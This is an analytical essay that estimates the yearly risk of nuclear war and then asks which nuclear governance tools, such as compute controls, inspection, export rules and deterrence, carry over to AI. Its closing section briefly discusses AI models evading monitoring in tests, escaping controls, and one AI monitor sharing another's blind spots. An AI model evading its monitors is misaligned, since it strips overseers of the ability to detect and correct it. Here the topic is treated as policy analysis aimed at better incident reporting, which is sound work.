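No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war with each other. This record alone is weak evidence of how likely a war was, though some people take it as proof that deterrence works and others as proof of luck. The record does rule out some high estimates. Analysts have tried to narrow the range further by studying close calls and by asking experts.

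### What 81 years without a nuclear war can show

Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is the same every year, p. The chance of getting through one year without one is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through 81 years is (1 − p)^81. If p were 1 percent, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would be 0.99^81, or about 44 percent.

The same formula gives an upper bound. Statisticians commonly reject a value if it would have made the observed result less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − p)^81 equal to 0.05 gives

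p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6 percent

The true figure need not be anywhere near 3.6 percent, because every lower figure, including zero, fits the record better.

To get a single best guess, we can use a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible at the start, then after n years with s wars the expected chance of a war next year is

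(s + 1) / (n + 2) = (0 + 1) / (81 + 2) ≈ 1.2 percent

The estimate depends heavily on its starting assumption. That assumption treats yearly risks above and below 50 percent as equally plausible, which nobody believes. Another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to risks near 0 and 100 percent, halves the estimate to 0.6 percent.

| Constant yearly risk | Chance of no war in 81 years | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
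|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.3% | 78% | 26% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Over 99.9% |

The record of no nuclear war is only about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent (a 92 percent chance) as it is if the risk is 1 percent (a 44 percent chance). It would take about 330 years without a nuclear war for the record to be twenty times as likely at the lower risk.

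The risk has not been constant. Until 1949 only the United States had the bomb, so a war between nuclear powers was impossible. Counting from that year raises the upper bound to 3.8 percent and Laplace's estimate to 1.3 percent. More seriously, a few dangerous weeks may account for most of the risk. Suppose the chance of war was one in three in 1962 and 0.1 percent in every other year. The chance of no war is then about 62 percent, the same as with a constant risk of 0.6 percent. The record fits both histories equally well, but they imply different risks for next year. In the first, the risk is very low unless a crisis breaks out, and then it is hundreds of times higher.

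Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, accepts that the risk varied but still defends a constant figure. He argues in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* that nobody can tell when the next crisis will come, so an average may be the only possible forecast. An average is reasonable for the next century but a poor guide to any particular year.

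### Breaking the path to war into steps

Hellman uses Concorde to show that the early steps towards a disaster can reveal the danger before the disaster happens. Concorde's tyres burst at least thirty times as often as those of other jets, and about one burst in ten punctured a fuel tank. Yet it had the best safety record of any airliner, because no passenger had died in a Concorde crash before July 2000. That month, a burst tyre led to a fire that destroyed an aircraft.

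The yearly risk of nuclear war from one path is the rate of triggering events multiplied by the chance that each one escalates to nuclear war. Hellman published such an estimate in 2008, but only for a full-scale war that grew out of a crisis over Cuba. He explained the steps in a later course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
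| An event that could cause a Cuban crisis | 6% a year | Three events in 50 years |
| The event causes a crisis | 1 in 3 | Only one of the three did |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Judgement |
| Nuclear use leads to full-scale war | 10–50% | Judgement |

Multiplying the low values gives a yearly chance of 0.02 percent, and multiplying the high ones gives 0.5 percent. The three events were the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe.

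Hellman calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a war could start, but it is a lower bound only if the four inputs are about right. The first two come from history, but they depend on one person's choice of three events. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) argues that he should have given ranges for these too, since history could easily have produced one such event or five.

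Participants in the 1962 crisis gave very different estimates of the third input, the chance that such a crisis leads to nuclear use. Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, quoted him as putting the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, thought they were about one in a hundred, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled seeing no real risk of a nuclear exchange. With one such crisis every 50 years, Kennedy's odds would mean a risk of 0.7 to 1 percent a year, and Bundy's would mean 0.02 percent.

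Hellman gave less weight to Bundy's and Dillon's estimates because they didn't know about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes or the battlefield warheads in Cuba. That is a good reason to think their odds were too low, but Kennedy didn't know about these weapons either, so his higher estimate was not better informed. Bunn and others present Kennedy's remark as a guess about nuclear war, but he was talking about war, which might have stayed conventional.

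Hellman now prefers a simpler argument, which puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war from all causes at about 1 percent a year, or between 0.3 and 3 percent. He rejects 10 percent because the chance of surviving 60 years would then have been less than one in 500. He rejects 0.1 percent because expecting current policies to work for about 1,000 years seems too optimistic to him. Evidence supports the first rejection, but the second rests on intuition, because 60 years without such a war fits 0.1 percent better than 1 percent. He reports that most of the roughly 1,000 people he has informally asked share his intuition, but they have no better evidence than he has.

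Hellman raised his estimate sharply during the war in Ukraine. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compared the earlier risk to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years and the new risk to playing once a year. With a six-chambered gun, that is a rise from about 1 percent a year to 17 percent. Even at the higher rate, there is a 48 percent chance of getting through four years of war without a nuclear attack, so the absence of one since then is only weak evidence against his estimate.

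### A model of false alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false warning. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The model adds the rates of events when any one of them is enough, and when several must happen together, it multiplies the rate of the first by the chance of each of the others.

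In the model, a false alarm moves up through three levels of American conference call, with the president included only at the third. The United States held 999 first-level calls and six second-level calls from 1977 to 1983. It is not known to have ever held a third-level call.

The model also allows for crises, when officers might take a weaker warning seriously. It puts the chance of a crisis between 0 and 6 percent a year, with 2 percent the most likely value, and assumes that each crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. Both ranges are based on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, a computer repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time picking values at random from their ranges.

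| Yearly chance of a launch on false warning | Median | Mean | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02–7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001–5% |

In the first case, about half the risk comes from crises, even though the model's inputs imply that the two countries are in crisis for an average of only 14 hours a year.

The weakest input is the chance that a leader who receives a convincing false alarm will launch. No leader ever has, and Barrett and colleagues knew of only one such alarm, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. They estimated the chance with the reasoning behind Laplace's rule, by which one alarm without a launch gives an average chance of one in three. That figure mostly reflects how little anyone knows. Oddly, the same method also raises the estimated chance that each false alarm reaches the president if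 false alarms become rarer, because there are fewer past cases in which officers dismissed one.

The model also assumes that Russian procedures resemble American ones and that false alarms are still as common as they were around 1980. Nobody outside the military can check the second assumption, because NORAD stopped releasing the figures in the mid-1980s.

The record makes the top of the range unlikely. At 7 percent a year, the chance of no such launch from 1975, when the paper assumes the current systems began, to 2026 would be about 2.5 percent. The paper compares only its average with the record and does not use the record to narrow the range.

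Their comparisons of policies are more useful than the totals, since an error in the chance of launching would affect both sides of a comparison. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to decide, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent. If each country took its forces off alert half the time and the other couldn't tell when, the median risk would fall by about half.

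### Sixty incidents and no probability

The 2018 model by Baum and colleagues tries to cover every way a nuclear war could begin. It has 14 scenarios on two main branches. In one, a government that knows it is not under nuclear attack decides to strike first, after a crisis or during a conventional war. In the other, a government wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun. The total yearly rate is

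(threats that could provoke a first strike × chance that one does) + (false beliefs of attack × chance that one leads to a launch)

The paper lists 60 historical incidents that could be used to estimate the probability of nuclear war, but its authors deliberately didn't calculate one. They would have had to judge how close each incident came to war, and specialists disagree about that.

A count of incidents can't replace this judgement. If none of 60 incidents led to nuclear war, the method applied to years above gives an upper bound of about 5 percent on the average chance of war per incident. With 60 incidents in the 72 years the paper covers, that makes an upper bound of about 4 percent a year, which we could have calculated from the 72 years without a nuclear war alone. Close calls add information only if we can learn from documents and witnesses what would have had to change for each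 to end in war.

Lundgren's *What Are the Odds* (2013) used Bayes' rule to combine the chances of nuclear war through a crisis, an accident or a conventional war. It concluded that the expected chance of nuclear war over the period studied, about 65 years, was more than 50 percent. That is a little more than 1 percent a year if the chance was the same every year. A committee of the US National Academies was more cautious, noting in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of either.

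### What experts and skilled forecasters expect

The largest survey of specialists comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, for the probability that by 2045 nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median answer was 5 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters. A separate sample of the American public gave 10 percent.

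These answers amount to about 0.24, 0.05 and 0.5 percent a year over the 21 years from the survey to 2045. They leave out smaller nuclear attacks, such as a single battlefield strike, so the chance of any nuclear use would be higher.

The more worried respondents pointed to new military technology, proliferation, the decline of arms control and wars involving nuclear powers. The less worried thought deterrence had worked for a long time, safety systems had improved and most governments would act rationally. The experts put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25 percent, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. They thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but gave such fighting only a 5 percent chance by 2030. An accidental nuclear explosion would not have changed the median respondent's forecast.

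It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters have beaten specialists before, but mostly on questions that resolved within months, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence they can forecast well over decades. Experts know more about the subject, but people who think nuclear war is likely may be more inclined to study it for a living. Few of the experts came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and they answered in spring 2024, before the attacks on Iran and the expiry of New START.

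Such answers are hard to check. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 specialists about the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world, and their median answer was 20 percent within ten years. No attack occurred in that time, but that was the likely outcome even if the estimate was right. Barrett and colleagues suspected that the questionnaire's design had pushed the answers up.

In the 2024 survey's second round, respondents judged several policies. The median expert thought that a secure network connecting the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25 percent, and the median superforecaster thought 15 percent. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which describes a later article on the same survey, adds that respondents considered two much-discussed reforms less important, namely promising not to use nuclear weapons first and ending the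 American president's sole authority to order a launch.

The estimates look more alike than they are, because each counts a different event.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | Nuclear war between nuclear powers | 1.2% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war from a Cuban crisis | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, later | Full-scale war from any cause | 0.3–3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch on false warning | 0.9% (median) |
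| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

The false-alarm model's estimate of the risk from one cause is nearly four times the experts' estimate for all causes. An American or Russian launch would very probably kill more than 10 million people, so the different definitions don't explain much of the gap. The experts' figure seems more believable, mainly because the model is based on so little evidence about whether leaders would launch. But even 0.24 percent a year adds up to a chance of about one in five over a century.

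### Luck, disobedience and safeguards

These estimates depend more on how dangerous the known incidents were than on how many there were. Lewis and colleagues conclude in their Chatham House study that the world has been lucky, and that individuals acting "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance" prevented disaster several times. Benoît Pelopidas, the critic of proliferation forecasts, co-wrote the study.

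By contrast, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais argues in a 2017 article, cited by Baum and colleagues, that no incident since the Second World War has come close to nuclear war. If he is right, safeguards and leaders' caution stopped each incident well before that point.

Disobedience did less to prevent nuclear war than the Chatham House study suggests. Judging whether a warning was false was part of Petrov's job, and no reliable source shows Arkhipov refusing an order. The clearest case of an officer acting without permission in 1962 is Grechko's decision to shoot down an American plane, which made war more likely. Ignoring procedure can therefore raise the risk of war as well as lower it.

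The argument from luck is stronger. Kennedy decided against invading Cuba without knowing about the battlefield warheads there. He was cautious for other reasons, and his caution happened to avert a danger that no American safeguard addressed.

Tertrais's view fits the computer errors of 1979 and 1980 much better than it fits B-59, where the safeguards were the other men on board. Officers dismissed nearly all the first-level alarms in those two years, and none reached the third level, so the system worked as its designers intended.

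The two views are also easier to reconcile than they seem. Suppose each of the 60 incidents had a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. Tertrais could correctly say that any one of them was far from war. Yet the chance that at least one would have led to war is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45 percent, so we would still have been fairly lucky to avoid it. If the chance was 0.1 percent each, the total is only 6 percent, and luck would have mattered little. To decide between these figures, a historian would have to distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 0.1 percent risk, and the surviving evidence is rarely good enough for that.

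### What survivors can't observe

A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nobody to estimate the risk. Anyone making an estimate will therefore find no such war in the historical record, however likely one was, and can't use its absence to work out the chance. Baum and colleagues give this as one reason why the historical frequency may understate the risk.

The size of the effect depends on how many people would survive. Let q be the chance of no war in 81 years, and s the share of people who would still be around after one. Then

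P(no war in the record, given someone to look at it) = q / (q + s(1 − q))

The record would count in full if everyone survived a war (s = 1), but it would not count at all if nobody did (s = 0), because the formula would then give 1 whatever the risk. The upper bound on the yearly risk would rise from 3.6 to 4.4 percent if a war killed half of humanity, and to 6.3 percent if it killed nine people in ten. Philosophers disagree about whether to weight the evidence by the number of observers at all. Either way, the correction is modest unless a war would kill nearly everyone. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, a study from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, concludes that a nuclear war would be a global catastrophe but would not threaten humanity's existence.

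Secrecy may hide more than this does. If China or North Korea has kept incidents quiet, the true number of close calls is higher than the known number. But secrecy can also make a famous incident look worse than it was, as it may have with the 1995 rocket alarm.

Opening the Russian archives on 1962 and 1995 could therefore raise or lower the estimates, and would probably teach us more than waiting. Another ten years without a nuclear war would shift the odds between a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and one of 1 percent by less than a tenth.

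## Which parts of nuclear containment carry over to AI

People who want to control artificial intelligence often look to nuclear weapons for a precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language studies that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, selected through searches of academic databases and the web. The studies cover four areas: early attempts to control a powerful new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

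Hatz's main finding is that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even though the two technologies have little in common. Nuclear history supplies both concepts, such as deterrence, and examples of failed policies. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments seriously considered some radical ones in the 1940s.

This is a low bar, because the analogy can hardly fail if learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI also counts as a useful lesson. Hatz also left out work that discusses the analogy without studying a nuclear case or making recommendations, so the 43 studies probably overrepresent people who found something to borrow. A stricter test is to ask, for each thing that restrained nuclear weapons, whether the conditions that made it work also exist for AI.

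### Chips in place of uranium

Developers train an AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute, meaning these chips and the data centres that hold them, is the easiest ingredient to govern. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold.

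*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares a chip to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and training to enrichment. The supply of chips is even more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips. They think nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today. Kemp's argument that almost any state could make a basic centrifuge therefore doesn't apply to advanced chips yet, although centrifuges also looked out of reach until ordinary manufacturing could produce them.

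Large data centres are also easier to find than centrifuge plants. One with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips (introduced in 2022) draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. That is 5,000 watts per square metre, about thirty times as much as a typical centrifuge plant and half as much as the old diffusion plants. The row of cooling towers needed to remove this heat looks unusual from above beside such a small building. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

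Whether that is good enough depends on how much computing an agreement would forbid. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training runs above a fixed number of operations. One sets the limit at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, a hidden data centre would take the following times to exceed each limit.

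| Hidden chips (H100 or equivalent) | What gives them away | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal, though not impossible | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on a small building | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 290 days | 80 years |
| 100 | Little; they fit in a 12-metre container | 290 days | 8 years | 800 years |

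A limit of 10^27 looks enforceable, because a data centre too small for satellites to detect would take decades to exceed it. A thousand chips could exceed a limit of 10^24 in a month, so that limit does not look enforceable. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than researchers using public sources can, but sites would be harder to find if a government were hiding them.

The limits on computing would have to come down over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less of it. Inspectors would then have to look for ever smaller data centres. Enrichment machines have also improved enormously, but a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium still takes about 193 separative work units, and a bomb needs roughly as much of this uranium as before. Nuclear inspectors can therefore use the same significant quantity for decades.

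An agreement would also have to deal with chips already sold. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips.

### What inspectors could verify

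Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is cautiously optimistic about inspection. Baker finds that the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear agreement has had no known major failure, and that governments accepted more intrusion than one might expect. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their missile bases were. Companies worried about their trade secrets might accept precautions similar to the covers that hid warheads from inspectors.

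Inspectors could also keep accounts of computing, much as the IAEA does for uranium. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do it. The operator declares what the chips have been doing. Inspectors rerun parts of the declared work on chips that both sides trust and check that the results match. Separately, power meters show roughly how much computing the data centre did in total. If the declared work adds up to less than that, the operator has to explain the difference. As with plutonium accounting, the method will miss a violation smaller than the measurement error.

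This is one of six methods they describe, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. Governments could start using these quickly, but it is unclear how well they would work against a determined cheat. The three technical methods could be more precise, but engineers have yet to build or test much of the equipment, and without much more research a cheat could probably get around them.

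Even with perfect records of computing, inspectors would know little about what a model can do. Uranium gives off radiation and leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, and its enrichment level shows how close it is to being usable in a bomb. No measurement of a chip or a file gives comparable information about AI. Inspectors would have to test the model itself, and the same model may be able to help both a doctor and a hacker.

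### Copies and export controls

The analogy between chips and fissile material breaks down once training ends. A country that learned how to build a bomb still had to make the material for it, but anyone who gets a trained model's weights already has the finished product. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Running a model also takes far less computing than training it. Once a developer publishes the weights, others can copy them for free, and Sastry and colleagues conclude that someone with moderate skill could use them to get around the controls on training altogether.

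Some companies publish their models' weights, and other people can then run and modify these open-weight models without permission. In late 2026 the best of them are Chinese, and they trail the best public models by some months. Leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. For now, keeping a model secret gives its owner a lead of months over anyone who downloads a free one, which is shorter than the four years the Soviet Union took to match the American bomb.

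The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and later extended the rules to more than a dozen countries, but it has since relaxed them in part. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip than the rules had allowed until then, with the American government taking a quarter of the revenue. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has also made exceptions to its rules, as it did for India, but it needed the agreement of all its members, whereas an American president can change the chip rules alone.

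Epoch attributes only 1.12 million of the 20.2 million chips in its count to China, or about 5.5 percent. This understates the computing power available to Chinese companies, because they can also rent it abroad. Still, they are only months behind with a small share of the world's chips, which suggests that a shortage slows a capable competitor but doesn't stop it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest replacing bans on whole countries with checks on how buyers use the chips. This would be closer to the nuclear rules, under which a country can buy a reactor if it accepts safeguards. But a buyer who uses the chips as agreed can still publish the resulting model, so the checks would have to cover the model too.

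### An "IAEA for AI"

Several leaders of AI companies want an international agency for AI. Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed one in 2023, modelled on the IAEA. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, advocated an international institution when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*). Such an agency could set safety standards, inspect data centres and help poorer countries benefit from the technology.

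Vermeer (2024) writes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that a structure like the nuclear one might suit AI only if the AI threatens serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor. The largest training runs meet the last two conditions today, but a published model that runs on a few chips meets neither, however dangerous it is.

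Countries that accept the IAEA's safeguards inspections get access to civilian nuclear technology in return. An AI agency could offer chips or access to advanced models on similar terms. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that such arrangements can reproduce the inequality they are meant to correct if poorer countries can use the inspection system but have no say in how it is run. Governments without nuclear weapons have made a similar complaint about the NPT for decades.

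Some researchers doubt that an agency like the IAEA would work for AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an "IAEA for AI" would copy the original without its "epistemic foundation" unless inspectors find something in AI that they can measure as they measure nuclear material. Many of the studies in Hatz's review also argue that AI advances faster than diplomats negotiate, that private companies develop most of it, and that no event like Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger.

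Speed is a serious problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps. Baker recommends starting early with a weak system whose powers members can expand without renegotiating everything. The first IAEA safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. After the failure in Iraq, changes that a majority of members could approve, such as new inspection technology, came fairly quickly, but each country had to ratify the Additional Protocol separately, and some still refuse.

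The IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, and it depends on the Security Council to act when they cheat. The United States and China lead in AI, and each has a veto in the Council. An "IAEA for AI" that had to restrain them would therefore be less like NPT safeguards than like New START, under which two rivals inspected each other for as long as both found it useful.

### The Baruch Plan

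In 1946 the United States proposed putting all nuclear technology, including its own bombs, under international control. Several studies in Hatz's review treat this attempt as a warning.

The idea came from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Its advisers, led by Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections would never be enough. They wanted a United Nations authority to own all uranium and plutonium and carry out every dangerous activity, while countries ran power stations on fuel it supplied. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. The plan relied partly on "denaturing" the fuel so it could not easily be used in a bomb, but denaturing turned out not to work.

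Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, made it tougher. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), he insisted on swift punishment for violators, with no right of veto. The Soviet Union would also have to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The Americans could therefore have learned a great deal and then withdrawn without giving up much. The Soviet Union responded by proposing to keep the veto and reverse the order, so that every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

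Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". Trust had been collapsing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. But the order of the steps still matters for any AI agreement, because a leader that keeps its advantage until everyone else has submitted to inspection asks its rivals to take all the risk.

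Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that a rival will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast 1946 with 1968, when the superpowers could agree on the NPT because each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They think a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would look like. Their view may be too pessimistic about small steps, since the hotline and the atmospheric test ban came within a year of the Cuban crisis, well before the NPT.

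### What secrecy can buy

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, uses Los Alamos to argue against leaving AI safety research until the last moment. According to Hatz, Ord points out that Soviet spies got the key ideas out of Los Alamos despite its extreme security. An AI laboratory with equally good security should expect to lose its ideas at a similar rate. Rivals would then stay close behind, leaving the laboratory little time for the safety work that some people hope it could do while keeping its discoveries secret.

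The Soviet case may even overstate how well secrecy would work for AI. Despite having the stolen information, Soviet scientists needed years to get enough material for a bomb, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights can start using the model almost at once. Securing the weights therefore matters more than securing the bomb's design did, although the ideas behind a model may leak even if the weights don't.

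Governments have also been poor judges of what to hide. Days after Hiroshima, the United States published an official account of how it had made the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and worried constantly about Soviet spying, supported publication because he wanted to draw a clear line between what people could and could not discuss. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Groves had a passage about a reactor problem cut from the second edition, and Soviet readers noticed the deletion by comparing the two editions.

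AI could raise the same questions in cryptography. Suppose a company's model finds a weakness in a code that protects bank transfers. Publishing the details would help thieves as well as the engineers who have to fix it, so a government might ask the company to keep the finding secret, or even to stop looking for other weaknesses.

Secrecy would be easier to justify here than it was in 1945. Engineers can replace a vulnerable code, so even a few months' delay gives them time to protect people, whereas nobody could make cities resistant to atomic bombs in the years before the first Soviet test. But the delay may be short, since another laboratory with a similar model could find the same weakness without stealing anything.

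### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Mutual assured destruction is the situation in which two countries can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither dares to attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapted the idea to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call their version "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, and it is meant to stop any country from racing to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It works like this:

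1. A country begins a project that could give it superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals find out through espionage. They fear that the country will use the system to dominate them, or will lose control of it.
3. The rivals sabotage the project, at first with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training. If that fails, they attack its power supply or bomb the data centres.
4. Every country expects this response, so none of them starts such a project.

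The plan has some technical basis, because a frontier data centre is large, sits above ground and needs constant power and cooling, which makes it much easier to damage than an Iranian enrichment hall inside a mountain. The plan's supporters propose to reduce the risk of a wider war by making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities.

But mutual assured destruction requires a country to act only after an attack that nobody could miss, whereas MAIM requires it to act first, on a judgement about what a rival's computers are about to produce. Outsiders could say how close Iran's uranium was to 90 percent enrichment, and they still disagreed about whether Iran was building a bomb. AI has no agreed threshold, and the country under suspicion can truthfully say that it is training a commercial product.

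The record of attacks on nuclear programmes is not encouraging either. Stuxnet delayed Iran by months at most, and the raid on Osirak drove Iraq's work into secrecy. An AI developer could also keep copies of a half-trained model in several places, so that an attack would destroy expensive chips but not the training already done. And Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when they were attacked, whereas the United States and China both have them.

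Another paper in Hatz's review, by Baum and three colleagues, proposes the opposite kind of deterrence. It suggests that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This threat and MAIM's threat of sabotage can't both work at once. If fear of retaliation protects data centres, nobody will believe the threat to sabotage them. If the sabotage threat is believable, retaliation may follow and the two countries could be at war. MAIM may well describe how a future crisis would begin, but that is a reason to want an agreement before the crisis starts.

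### Giving up something that pays

Most governments that could have built a bomb decided they had little use for one, and countries such as Sweden and Italy lost nothing commercially by stopping. AI is much harder to give up because it both earns money and promises military advantages.

The value of nuclear weapons levels off. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country gains little from more weapons once it can retaliate after a first strike, and they see no obvious plateau of this kind for AI. Horowitz and Kahn write in AI Frontiers that a country either has the bomb or doesn't, and that even an old bomb transforms its position, while the value of AI rises continuously. The superpowers still kept building for decades after they could destroy each other, but the plateau gave France and Britain a reason to stop at a few hundred warheads. An AI company that is slightly behind has no similar reason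 to stop.

A fairer comparison is with nuclear technology as a whole. The NPT allows countries to generate electricity from reactors, and an AI agreement could similarly allow nearly all uses and forbid only the largest training runs or certain abilities. Restraint would then require giving up much less. Such an agreement would work best if inspectors could tell what is forbidden from what is allowed, as they can tell uranium enriched to 90 percent from uranium enriched to 5 percent. This is harder with AI because the same ability often has both kinds of use. A model that is good at finding flaws in software, for example, is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them.

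Security guarantees may have a more promising counterpart in access to another country's AI. A government that relies on this access only has to trust that the supplier will keep selling it, which is a far easier promise to keep than an ally's promise to risk its own cities in a nuclear war. Many governments may therefore see no need to train a frontier model of their own. But the supplier could still cut them off, and fear of this could lead them to build their own, much as South Korea started a secret nuclear weapons program in the 1970s when it doubted American protection.

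That leaves the countries and companies leading AI development. Governments can order companies to stop, though not one another, but they will hesitate if a rival's companies would carry on. The superpowers overcame a similar problem in the 1960s because neither wanted more nuclear states. Asterisk recounts that serious negotiations on the NPT began in 1965, and they succeeded in the middle of the Cold War. The United States and China could have a comparable interest in keeping the most dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states. But an agreement to slow their own AI development would require much more of them than the NPT required of the superpowers, which were allowed to keep the nuclear weapons they already had.

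### Accidents, alarms and locks

Much of what people know about American nuclear accidents came out decades later, when journalists and researchers requested the files. The engineers working at the time needed that information more than the public did. The switch that prevented a nuclear explosion in North Carolina in 1961 had moved by accident in some thirty other incidents. That pattern was visible only to someone who collected reports of failures that had done no harm.

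AI developers face the same problem when a model evades its monitoring during a test. Nobody gets hurt, and the company has every reason to fix the fault quietly. In one of the studies Hatz reviews, Ortega examines reporting systems in nuclear power and aviation and recommends that developers decide in advance which events they must report. Otherwise, people find reasons to call an event minor once it has happened. The nuclear record also suggests sending reports to someone outside the organisation, since American officials delayed replacing bombs that worried their own safety engineers.

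Rival governments will find it harder to share such reports. Ding, another author in the review, studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing the more complex technologies required a lot of trust, because explaining them could expose secrets. A description of how a model escaped its controls may also reveal how the model works.

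At Goldsboro, one crash defeated several safeguards at once. Safeguards on AI could also fail together. A company that uses one AI model to watch another may have less protection than it thinks if both were trained on similar data and miss the same problems.

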